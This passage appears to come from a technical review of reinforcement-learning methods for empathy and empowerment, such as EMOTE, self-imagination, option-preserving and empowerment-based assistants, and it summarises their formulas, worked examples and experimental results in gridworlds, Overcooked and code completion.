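Senadeera and colleagues released EMOTE as a preprint in 2023 and presented a revised version at a conference in 2024. Like their sympathetic agent, an EMOTE agent watches another agent act and infers its rewards. But it explains the other's actions with its own value function, which an Empathic DQN agent also uses when it imagines itself in the other's place. Empathic DQN makes this swap with a hand-written rule, which assumes that both agents have the same preferences. An EMOTE agent learns how to translate the other's situation into its own terms, so their preferences can differ.

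### Different tastes of similar strength

The researchers illustrate the idea with sweets. Someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice finds it hard to relate to a person enjoying liquorice. If they imagine that the person is eating chocolate, they can understand the enjoyment and estimate its strength. Senadeera and colleagues call two agents analogous if, for every feature one values, there is a feature the other values to a similar degree. A feature can also correspond to itself, like the wrapper, which neither person cares about.

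The preprint applies this to an agent that wants green pellets and another that wants red ones. The second agent has a red pellet to its left and a green one below it, so it moves left. In the same place, the first agent would move down. But if it imagined the colours swapped, it would move left too, and it could then treat the other's interest in red as equivalent to its own interest in green.

The method requires both agents to have the same possible states and actions, the other agent to follow a fixed policy, and the learning agent to know what the other observed and did at every step. Senadeera and colleagues compare this last requirement to robots sharing their sensor data. People don't supply such a record, so a household robot would first have to work out what each person can see.

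### The Imagination Network

EMOTE uses two neural networks in sequence. The Imagination Network takes the state *s* as the other agent observes it and outputs an altered version, the empathetic state *s*_e. A copy of the learning agent's own Q-network then assigns a value to each action in *s*_e, and a softmax converts these values into probabilities π(*a* | *s*_e), as in the sympathetic agent's classification step.

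Training adjusts only the Imagination Network. For each action *a* that the other agent took, it reduces this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\delta)\,\big[-\ln \pi(a\mid s_e)\big]+\delta\,\lVert s-s_e\rVert_1$$

The expression in square brackets is the action error, which is large when the learning agent would probably have acted differently in the imagined state. The remaining term measures how much the network has altered the scene. The designer balances the two terms with δ, a number between 0 and 1.

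Suppose the learning agent gets a reward of 10 for eating a green pellet, the highest Q-value available afterwards is 5, and γ is 0.9. Stepping onto a neighbouring green pellet then has a Q-value of 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. Stepping onto a red one has a Q-value of, say, 8. The other agent steps left onto a red pellet when it could have stepped down onto a green one. With the original colours, the learning agent would choose left with probability 0.0015, and the action error is 6.5. With the colours swapped, the probability rises to 0.9985 and the error falls to 0.0015.

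If δ were 0, the network could generate any scene that produced the right action. Setting δ to 1 would make it copy the scene, and the agent would assume the other shares its preferences, as in Empathic DQN. Senadeera and colleagues found that high values of δ worked well because the network then reproduced the walls and floors, which mean the same to both agents. In one experiment they kept δ at 1 until the copies were accurate, then lowered it so the network could make changes. They warn in the preprint that training may be unstable because the two parts of the loss cannot both reach zero.

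### How the analogy selects one reward function

The agent recovers the other's reward by rearranging the Bellman equation, as the sympathetic agent does, but it uses its own Q-values for the imagined states:

$$\hat r_{\text{other}}(s,a)=Q_{\text{self}}(s_e,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{self}}(s'_e,a')$$

In the example, this gives 14.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 10, so the agent infers that the other values a red pellet as much as the agent values a green one.

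The sympathetic agent could add 100 to all its scores without changing its predictions. An EMOTE agent cannot shift its scores this way, because they come from a Q-function that it learned from real rewards. Senadeera and colleagues conclude that the inferred reward converges to a unique solution as the agent's own Q-values converge. The two agents' rewards are also on a similar scale, so the designer can add them without the rescaling that the sympathetic agent needed.

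But this uniqueness depends on the imagined scene, and several scenes can explain the same action. The learning agent would go left for a green pellet either one or three steps to its left, but the move would have a different value in each case. The penalty for altering the scene decides between them, and its strength depends on the designer's choice of δ. The analogy therefore narrows the possibilities by assumption, without further evidence about what the other agent wants.

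Minimizing the action error could also make the agent overestimate how strongly the other wants something. The error keeps falling as the value of the chosen action rises further above the alternatives. With two possible actions, a gap of 1 point gives an error of 0.31 and a gap of 6.5 points gives 0.0015. An imagined scene with more at stake therefore counts as a better explanation of the same move, unless the penalty on changes prevents it.

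The assumption of similar strength also determines how to compare the two agents' welfare. If the designer doubled all the learning agent's rewards, its Q-values would double, and so would the rewards it inferred for the other agent through the same imagined states. A person who cared ten times as much about liquorice as the agent does about chocolate would get no extra consideration.

Senadeera and colleagues describe two cases in which the analogy fails. If the other agent has more varied goals than the learning agent, the learning agent's model of it will be rudimentary. If the two have little in common, as when one collects items and the other explores, the network may find no suitable feature to substitute. Serious harms raise the same problem. An agent can recognise another's death as a disaster if it has lost many points by dying itself, but a robot that has experienced nothing as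 bad as a severe allergic reaction has no equivalent to substitute, though the network would still produce an imagined state and the formula would still produce a reward.

### Three agents and their pellets

The 2024 paper tests EMOTE in a gridworld where two other agents collect pellets of their own colours. The learning agent wins by collecting all its red pellets. It can take a shortcut over the others' pellets, but this destroys the pellets and earns it nothing. It trains on a weighted average of its own reward and the sum of the rewards it infers for the other two agents.

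The researchers tried two kinds of Imagination Network. The feature-based version translates the contents of each cell separately, while the image-based version transforms the whole view at once. They compared both with three existing inverse reinforcement learning methods and with a hand-written rule that replaced the others' pellets with the learning agent's.

| Method | Games won | First agent's pellets taken | Second agent's pellets taken |
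|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 2.38 ± 0.38 | 1.66 ± 0.33 |
| EMOTE, feature-based | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 1.88 ± 0.35 | 1.25 ± 0.31 |
| EMOTE, image-based | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 1.75 ± 0.35 | 1.08 ± 0.30 |
| Cascaded supervised learning | 0.87 ± 0.09 | 1.87 ± 0.33 | 1.33 ± 0.31 |
| Structured classification | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 2.29 ± 0.37 | 1.72 ± 0.36 |
| Relative entropy | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 1.90 ± 0.35 | 1.26 ± 0.31 |
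| Hand-written rule | 0.91 ± 0.07 | 1.75 ± 0.33 | 1.08 ± 0.30 |

The image-based version took 30% fewer of the others' pellets than the selfish agent and matched the hand-written rule. The feature-based version took 23% fewer, but the relative-entropy method took 22% fewer and won about as many games. EMOTE's advantage over that method in behavior is therefore small compared with the reported spread, but its advantage is clearer in the inferred rewards. Both versions of EMOTE inferred a positive reward for each of the other agents when it ate its own pellets, which the structured-classification and relative-entropy methods did not do consistently. Cascaded supervised learning, the method behind the sympathetic agent, again inferred a strongly negative reward for taking a step.

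### Doors, buttons and harm

Senadeera and colleagues then replaced the sympathetic agent's network for modelling the other agent with EMOTE and repeated the four button games. In the assistive games, the learning agent earns 10 for each of its pellets and loses 1 for pressing the button that opens the other agent's door. In the adversarial games, it earns 20 for each pellet and 10 for harming the other agent, and loses 50 if the other agent harms it.

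They also wrote two swaps by hand. One exchanges the colours of the two agents' pellets. The other does this and hides the button, because they assumed that an agent that cannot press a button doesn't care about it. The conference paper keeps only the second.

| Game | Measure (%) | Selfish | Sympathetic | EMOTE, feature-based | EMOTE, image-based | Hand-written swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
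| Assistive 1 | Opened the door | 44 ± 15 | 99 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 83 ± 11 | 100 |
| | Won | 80 ± 11 | 93 ± 5 | 93 ± 5 | 92 ± 6 | 93 ± 5 |
| Assistive 2 | Opened the door | 9 ± 7 | 17 ± 10 | 40 ± 15 | 38 ± 15 | 19 ± 11 |
| | Won | 89 ± 8 | 92 ± 6 | 94 ± 5 | 92 ± 6 | 92 ± 6 |
| Adversarial 1 | Harmed the other | 50 ± 15 | 45 ± 15 | 24 ± 12 | 17 ± 10 | 10 ± 7 |
| | Won | 46 ± 15 | 26 ± 13 | 40 ± 15 | 41 ± 15 | 34 ± 14 |
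| Adversarial 2 | Harmed the other | 29 ± 13 | 12 ± 9 | 10 ± 8 | 12 ± 9 | 3 ± 2 |
| | Won | 73 ± 13 | 31 ± 14 | 44 ± 15 | 47 ± 15 | 33 ± 14 |

EMOTE made the most difference in Adversarial 1, where it harmed the other agent at most half as often as the selfish agent did and won about as often. The two agents are also most alike there, since both want pellets and both can hurt each other. In Adversarial 2, where the other agent has no interest in pellets, EMOTE harmed it about as often as the sympathetic agent did and won slightly under half its games, compared with 73% for the selfish agent.

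The inferred rewards explain much of this. In both adversarial games, EMOTE inferred that the other agent receives a large negative reward when harmed, similar to the one the learning agent receives when it dies. The sympathetic agent missed this in Adversarial 1. EMOTE's inferred rewards were also similar across the two assistive games, whereas the sympathetic agent gave the button a large positive value in Assistive 1 and a slightly negative one in Assistive 2.

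The hand-written swaps caused less harm than either version of EMOTE. This is not surprising, because the researchers built the right analogy into the swaps, while EMOTE had to find it. The exception is Assistive 2, where EMOTE opened the door about twice as often as the swap that hides the button.

### What a person can see in the imagined states

The empathetic state has the same format as an ordinary state, so a designer can display the two side by side and see what the network has changed. In most of the examples, the network had replaced the learning agent's pellets with floor and given the other agent's pellets the learning agent's colour. It had inferred that the other agent ignores the learning agent's pellets and wants its own.

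The feature-based network also learned an analogy that is not visible on the board. In the adversarial games, a button status of 0 means that the other agent can harm the learning agent, and a status of 1 reverses their roles. In Adversarial 1, the network changed a status of 0 to 0.76 on average and a status of 1 to 0.24. It had learned that the other agent, when it can do harm, behaves as the learning agent does when the roles are reversed. The averages for Adversarial 2 were further apart, at 0.85 and 0.15, but the spread of 0.32 suggests that the network sometimes failed.

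In Assistive 2, the network sometimes turned the button into one of the learning agent's pellets. The button is in front of the door, and the other agent was probably heading for the pellet behind the door. A person can see from the image that the learning agent has mistaken an interest in the pellet for an interest in the button, but couldn't tell from the sympathetic agent's faulty weights what had caused them. The mistake may even have helped, because an agent that believes the other likes the button has an extra reason to press it. Senadeera and colleagues suggest instead that EMOTE's success over the swaps came from the learning agent having seen a lot of floor, which it can therefore value accurately.

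The images show which features the agent treats as equivalent, but a designer would still need the inferred rewards to check how much each is worth. Senadeera and colleagues interpreted the images themselves and did not test whether other people could use them to catch a wrong inference.

### Considerate self-imagination

EMOTE learns from what the other agent does, so it has little to learn from when that agent can hardly act. In the rescue gridworlds of Tong and colleagues, for example, the people sit in a water vat and never move. In Tong and colleagues' method, released at the end of 2024, the agent uses imaginary goals unrelated to its own task to estimate how much anyone could achieve from the other's position. This estimate does not use the other's behaviour.

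They call this self-imagination, and took the idea of random goals from attainable utility preservation. The program creates 30 reward functions, each of which gives random rewards between 0 and 1, and learns a set of Q-values for each one. It does not simulate separate worlds. After every real step, it asks what that step would have been worth under each imaginary reward function *Rᵢ*, and updates the corresponding values:

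$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big[Q_i(s,a),\;R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\Big]$$

Unlike ordinary Q-learning, this rule never lowers an estimate. That is reasonable in a gridworld where actions have predictable results. If results were more random, a dangerous action that once turned out well would keep its high value no matter how often it later failed.

To foresee side effects, the agent compares each action with doing nothing (∅) at the same moment and averages the losses over the *N* imaginary goals:

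$$p_{\text{side}}(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\min\big(0,\;Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\Big|$$

Tong and colleagues considered other reference states. Comparing with the initial state would penalise the agent for changes it had not caused. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted could penalise it repeatedly for smashing one vat.

The empathy term applies the same imaginary values to the other's situation, and it counts gains as well as losses:

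$$e(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(Q_i(s_{\text{other}},a)-Q_i(s_{\text{other}},\varnothing)\Big)$$

The total reward is *r*_own − α*p*_side + β*e*, divided by (α + β)/2. The division only changes the scale. Here β is a care weight, whereas in earlier sections it was the selfishness parameter.

A simplified calculation shows why random goals favour a rescue. Suppose each imaginary reward depends only on where the agent is. An agent stuck in one place receives 0.5 per step on average, because it cannot choose. An agent that can settle in any of 19 places can choose the best, which averages 0.95 per step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Tong and colleagues used, the stuck agent's expected total is about 50, while the free agent's is up to 95, minus the reward it misses while travelling to the best place. A trapped person is therefore badly off under almost any goal, so the agent need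 not know the person's goal.

The published empathy formula evaluates the learning agent's action as though the agent performed it in the other's place. An agent inside a vat stays trapped whatever it does, so smashing the vat would look no better than waiting, apart from random differences in the imaginary rewards. The accompanying text instead describes the term as the effect of the learning agent's action on the other. The experiments make sense if the program calculates this effect by comparing the person's position after the agent smashes the vat with their position after it does nothing.

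The method doesn't assume that both agents have the same task, but it does assume that they have similar abilities, so a robot that can reach every shelf would overlook a shorter cook's difficulty. Because the goals are random, the method also treats a wall socket and a food bowl as equally important to a cat. The program supplies the other's view directly, as in Empathic DQN, so the agent learns how to value that view rather than how to imagine it.

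### Smashing vats and saving people

In the six rescue gridworlds, the agent's own goal conflicts with preserving vats, rescuing a trapped person, or both. One smash destroys every vat next to the agent, up to four at once, so where the agent stands when it frees someone also matters.

Tong and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. Each cell in the table gives the share of vats still intact at the end of an episode, followed by the share of people rescued, both averaged over the last 100 training episodes.

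| Gridworld | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way | 3.8%, – | 99.5%, – | 0.7%, – | 99.2%, – |
| Person in a vat in the way | 1.3%, 98.7% | 99.7%, 0.3% | 0%, 100% | 0.2%, 99.8% |
| Person in a vat to one side | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.2%, 99.8% |
| C-shaped layout, nobody trapped | 49.9%, – | 66.6%, – | 49.7%, – | 66.6%, – |
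| C-shaped layout, person trapped | 50.2%, 0.3% | 73.3%, 0.2% | 49.8%, 99.8% | 50.2%, 99.5% |
| Rescue that needs a detour | 97.3%, 3.5% | 100%, 0% | 56.1%, 100% | 51.9%, 99.7% |

The second row shows the danger of penalising side effects without considering people. With the task reward alone, the agent rescued people only by accident. When the researchers added the penalty, the agent went around the vat and left the person inside. With the empathy term as well, it rescued the person in nearly every episode, and it still spared the vat when nobody was in it.

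The full method did less well in the C-shaped layout with nobody trapped, where only two-thirds of the vats survived. An agent with the task reward alone left half of them intact. If every run ended with either half the vats smashed or none, the full method spared them all only about a third of the time. Tong and colleagues say the agent avoids smashing vats when nobody needs help, which overstates its performance in this layout.

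The side-effect penalty made little difference when someone was trapped. In the last gridworld, the agent took a longer route to free the person from above, because smashing from the left would also have destroyed an empty vat. But slightly fewer vats survived there with the penalty than without it. Tong and colleagues suggest that sparing the vats may also be in the other person's interest. This follows from their formula, since smashing a vat can make some imaginary goals unreachable for anyone.

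The detours are the clearest improvement on Empathic DQN, which looks only one step ahead for the other agent. Tong and colleagues add their estimate to the reward, as the considerate agent's designers did, so the agent has an incentive to take the steps that lead to a rescue. The experiments do not separate the effect of this change from the effect of the random goals. Another experiment could do so by adding Empathic DQN's own estimate to the reward and repeating the detour tests.

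The results hardly changed in most gridworlds when Tong and colleagues varied α and β between 1 and 20. But with both at 1, the penalty was sometimes too weak to stop the agent from smashing empty vats to take a shortcut. The method also worked with a spiking neural network, a design closer to biological neurons. The researchers acknowledge that their gridworlds are still too simple.

### Imagining what the other sees

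EMOTE and self-imagination both start with the other agent's view of the scene. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains agents to construct that view themselves. A network in each agent takes the agent's observation and a label for one of the other players, and outputs what that player might be seeing. Its loss has the same form as EMOTE's, with one part for predicting the player's action and another for keeping the imagined view close to the agent's own. Because the label is an input, one network can handle all the other players, whereas EMOTE needs a new Imagination Network for each.

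The agent uses the imagined view to decide whether the other player has been friendly. It predicts what that player was likely to do, compares this with what the player did, and gives away part of its own reward in proportion to how much better the action was for it than expected. Suppose that in a two-player game, the other player can take an action worth 8 to the agent or one worth 2, and the agent thinks them equally likely, so it expects 5. If the other player takes the action worth 8, that player's share of the agent's reward is (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5.

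Under the same formula, a player whose help the agent predicts with certainty receives nothing, because it did exactly what the agent expected. A bystander who cannot affect the agent's reward also receives nothing. The formula suits the researchers' aim of encouraging cooperation without letting others exploit the agent, but it wouldn't protect people who have nothing to offer the agent.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies the difference between predicting others and caring about them. Its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent models its opponent with a copy of its own architecture and learns the opponent's tendencies by observing its moves. The agent weights the opponent's payoff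 by a separate parameter, λ, and its own payoff by 1 − λ.

With λ at 0, predicting the opponent better did not produce cooperation. With a high enough λ on both sides, the agents kept cooperating, but when only one agent cared, the other exploited it. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round against an opponent sure to defect, cooperating scores 5λ and defecting scores 1, so an agent cooperates when λ exceeds 0.2. Against an opponent sure to cooperate, the threshold is 0.4. An agent with λ at 0.5 therefore cooperates whatever it predicts, so it can be exploited even when it correctly predicts that the other will defect. Planning further ahead helped against opponents that return cooperation, and slightly reduced cooperation when the agent expected little in return.

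### Judging others by one's own rewards

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* applies perspective-taking to groups in which every agent is learning. Each agent trains a model of its own reward, then applies it to what another agent observed and did, to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place. Some versions also use the agent's own value function to estimate the other's future rewards. With this addition, the estimate resembles Empathic DQN's but also includes immediate rewards.

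In a game called Clean Up, five agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but the apples stop growing unless someone cleans a river for no reward. The most productive agents could see each other's true rewards and had objectives that favored high rewards for the others. They harvested 1,530 apples, but the two that earned the least did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing. Agents that estimated the others' rewards, used the look-ahead and had objectives that penalized inequality harvested about 12% less, but each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples. The look-ahead probably helped because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor by its past rewards, although apples will soon grow for it to eat.

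The look-ahead caused the harvest to collapse when each agent could see only the 15 × 15 cells around itself. The inequality-averse agents harvested nothing, even though their estimates of others' rewards had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true values. Without the look-ahead, they harvested 111 apples. Agents with access to the true rewards harvested 573 without the look-ahead and none with it. An agent can thus recognise that another has eaten an apple and still misjudge the other's prospects, because it has never learned the value of the other's part of the map. The damage depended on how the agents used the estimates. Agents designed to help the others do well, which used the estimates to weight their learning updates, still harvested about 1,280 apples.

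In a further experiment, two of the five agents received 2 points per apple instead of 1. In the self-referenced groups, the others could not detect this because each agent judged every apple by its own reward. The poorest agent still did better in these groups than in groups with access to the true rewards, by 224 to 117 among inequality-averse agents. But seeing the higher rewards did not change how agents divided the apples, so the experiment could not show how much harm wrong estimates might do. For agents whose rewards come from entirely different events, the researchers suggest starting with the agent's own reward model and correcting it from the others' behaviour.

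## Protecting others' options without estimating their goals

Every agent described so far depends on some estimate of how much another agent gains or loses. Tong and colleagues came closest to avoiding such an estimate, because they used random goals to measure how much anyone could achieve from a given position. Other researchers have built agents that don't estimate other people's rewards at all. These agents try to keep many options open for people and let them choose. A robot of this kind would keep a neighbour's door clear without first working out whether the neighbour wanted to go out.

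### A key that others can reach

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues included a version of this idea in the considerate agent. They describe each thing that a later user might do as an option, which in reinforcement learning means a skill with three parts: the set of states in which it can start, a policy for carrying it out, and a rule for when it ends. Their reward uses only the first part, the initiation set *I*. When the learning agent finishes in state *s′*, it receives:

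$$r_{\text{total}}=w\,r_{\text{own}}+\gamma\,c\sum_{I}P(I)\,\mathbb{1}[s'\in I]$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the option can start in *s′* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the probability that the next user will be able to start the option they want.

In the experiment, the agent takes a key, collects a package from a locked mail room and must leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents, A to E, may want a package later, and each is equally likely to be the next to try. Some of them cannot enter every room.

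| Care weight | Where the agent leaves the key | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the closest place | C and D (40%) |
| 5 | Room 2 | A, B, C and D (80%) |
| 25 | Common area, far away | everyone (100%) |

The agent loses 1 per step, so without discounting, the care weight is the largest number of extra steps it will take to turn an impossible option into a certain one. Choosing Room 2 over Room 1 raises the probability by 0.4, which is worth 0.4 at a care weight of 1 and 2 at a care weight of 5. The detour to Room 2 must therefore take one or two extra steps. By the same reasoning, the common area is between one and five steps further than Room 2.

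This reward doesn't depend on how far a user has to go for the key or how much anyone wants a package. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that multiplies each option by its value to the user, but it requires the estimates that the simpler version avoids. Even the simpler version needs a designer who can list the options and knows which rooms each person can enter.

### Empowerment in bits

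Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, needs no such list. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as the most information that a sequence of actions can carry about the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(\vec{A}\mid s)} I(\vec{A};S_T\mid s),\qquad I(\vec{A};S_T\mid s)=H(S_T\mid s)-H(S_T\mid \vec{A},s)$$

Here *A⃗* is a sequence of *T* actions and *S_T* is the state after the last action. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which equals log₂ *n* bits when there are *n* equally likely outcomes. The first entropy is the uncertainty about which state a person will end up in, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once their actions are known. Their difference is the mutual information, *I*. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing among the action sequences, so empowerment depends on what the person could do rather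 than what they usually do.

Suppose a person can reach any of eight cells within *T* steps, and each sequence of actions always leads to the same cell. The second entropy is then zero, and the first is largest when all eight cells are equally likely, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a robot closes a door and leaves only two cells within reach, empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. This 2-bit loss does not depend on what was behind the door.

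Because of the logarithm, losing one cell matters more to someone who has few. A person loses 1 bit going from two cells to one, but 0.19 bits going from eight to seven.

Empowerment also requires that the person's own actions affect the outcome. If a moving walkway carried the person to one of the eight cells at random, they could still end up in eight places, but their empowerment would be zero because their actions would carry no information about which one.

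Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, use simpler measures, which they call choice. One is the number of states the other agent can reach within a set number of steps. When every action has a predictable result, the logarithm of this number equals empowerment, but on the moving walkway the count would still be eight. Their altruistic agent learns to maximise the other's choice without knowing its goal. They tested it in gridworlds where it could open doors, in a foraging task, and in a game of tag where it could protect another player from pursuers. The agent did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

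### Clearing a path to an unknown goal

Du and colleagues added a person's empowerment, multiplied by a coefficient that acts as a care weight, to an assistant's reward. In their first experiment, a simulated person stood in a gridworld behind blocks too heavy for them to move. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which cell the person wanted to reach. It measured empowerment by simulating 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different final states.

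They compared it with assistants that inferred the goal. These assistants start with a list of candidate cells and update the probability that each is the goal as they watch the person move. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, followed by the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| What the assistant uses | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
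|---|---|---|
| The true goal | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.9 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100%, 4.4 | 100%, 2.6 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92%, 4.5 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.4 | 50%, 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.2 | 100%, 4.8 |

Goal inference is the better method when its list of possible goals is short and correct, but it fails in up to half the trials when the list is wrong or very long. In every failure, the assistant puts a block on top of the true goal. The person walks up to the block and waits, which gives the assistant no new information, so neither moves again. An assistant that valued the person's empowerment would have moved the block. Real people might get out of this impasse by pointing or complaining, which the simulated person could not do.

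The second experiment used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A program called a copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Twenty people played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that also received a bonus based on empowerment. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the bonus. The bonus led the copilot to steady the craft and slow it down, which made it easier to steer.

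When Du and colleagues set the coefficient on the empowerment bonus too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The goal of the game is to land, but landing lowers empowerment because the craft can no longer reach the many places it could reach from the air.

### Measuring empowerment in larger worlds

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. A person with five possible actions at each step has 125 sequences of three steps and almost ten million of ten. Sampling helps only up to a point, since 1,000 simulated futures contain at most 1,000 different final states and so cannot produce an estimate above 10 bits.

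For the lander, Du and colleagues therefore replaced empowerment with the variance of the final positions in ten random simulations. This is fast, but it measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Two cells ten steps apart have a variance of 25 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while eight cells in a row have a variance of only 5.25 but an empowerment of 3 bits. In the gridworld, an agent using this measure still freed the person in 99% or 100% of trials, but the person took 8.8 steps from the corner and 6.7 from the centre.

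In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) showed how to learn the quantity from experience. They use effective empowerment, which drops the maximum from the definition and measures how much a person's actions influence the future given how that person actually behaves. Their program learns two predictions of later states, one with the person's current action and one without it. If knowing that the person stepped left makes a later state four times as likely, the action carried log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about that state. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two predictions on this logarithmic scale.

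In the blocks gridworld with two blocks, the new method eventually matched Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then ran tests in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program that imitated human play played the person's part. The table shows the average scores.

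| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment scored 21% to 40% higher than random assistance. The comparison with reward inference is less informative, because reward inference scored barely higher than random assistance in the first two kitchens and far lower in the third. A more capable form of reward inference might have matched effective empowerment.

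The same paper proves a link between empowerment and reward. Let *V̄* be the average total reward of people whose goals vary, and let β measure how reliably they choose better actions over worse ones. If γ is close enough to 1, then:

$$\bar{V}\ge\frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

Here *e* is the constant 2.718 and ℰ is effective empowerment summed over time. For people with the same β, quadrupling the empowerment doubles the guaranteed minimum. The proof assumes that people can eventually reach every state and that their goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are not, since far more people want to get through a doorway than to stand in a particular corner. The guarantee also applies to the average over people, so any one person could still do badly.

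### Stopping where the person has a choice

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to large language models (LLMs) that suggest code while a programmer types. A programmer who writes routine code has little influence on what comes next, because it is predictable. The assistant learns to fill in the routine part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

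To create training examples, a program picks a random point in an existing solution and finds the longest continuation that a language model considers likely enough:

$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\;-\log_2 p(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid\text{text so far})<\eta\,\}$$

Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes, and η is a threshold. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. With η at 0.32, the continuation must have a joint probability above 2^−0.32 = 0.80. The first two tokens have a joint probability of 0.86 and the first three have 0.77, so the assistant learns to suggest two.

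In simulated tests, another language model played the programmer. The training raised the rate of correct solutions by 192% on average, compared with an assistant trained on similar text without the stopping rule. Eighteen people then tried the assistant for 15 minutes and an untrained model, which could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time, for another 15 minutes.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
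|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. They each accepted about 17 of its suggestions, compared with about 21 from the other assistant, so they preferred the one that wrote less of their code. They may have liked where it stopped, or they may have liked being interrupted less. The study used a threshold of 4, which allows any continuation with a joint probability above about 6% and is much looser than completing only what is obvious.

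### Options nobody wants

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues object that empowerment may depend on features that people have no interest in controlling. A panel of ten light switches can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so a person who can set them all has 10 bits of empowerment from the panel. The door in the earlier example gave only 2 bits, so an assistant that maximised total empowerment would choose giving someone the panel over letting them out of the room.

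A designer could count only the person's position and ignore the lights, but this requires judging what matters to people, which the method was supposed to avoid. Effective empowerment is a more general remedy, because switches that the person never touches add nothing to it.

However, effective empowerment also undervalues options that people rarely use. Suppose someone leaves a building by the front door 99 times out of 100 and by the fire exit once. The choice between the two is worth 1 bit under the original definition but only 0.08 bits under the effective version, so a robot would lose very little by blocking the fire exit. A person who always did the same thing in the same situation would have no effective empowerment to protect.

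People also give up options on purpose, so the problem with the hovering lander can recur where more is at stake. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer choices of holiday afterwards, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages parenthood for this reason.

The choice of reference state can reduce this problem. An agent could compare the person's empowerment after its action with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and count only the losses. It would then have no reason to stop people from giving up options themselves, because those options would also disappear if it did nothing. Such an agent would avoid removing people's options but would not add any, much like the loss version of the considerate agent.

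### The person the assistant does not serve

Empowering one person can disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues put an assistant in 5×5 gridworlds with a user, whom it had to help, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, and a new goal then appeared elsewhere. The assistant could move the boxes that got in their way. One kind of assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and another inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither received a reward for the bystander's empowerment.

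The researchers counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over the episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each level of ability.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts where maximising the user's empowerment disempowers the bystander | Layouts where inferring the user's goal does so |
|---|---|---|
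| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two assistants are statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and learned to freeze the bystander whenever the user was near. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for the movements and gained less by stopping them.

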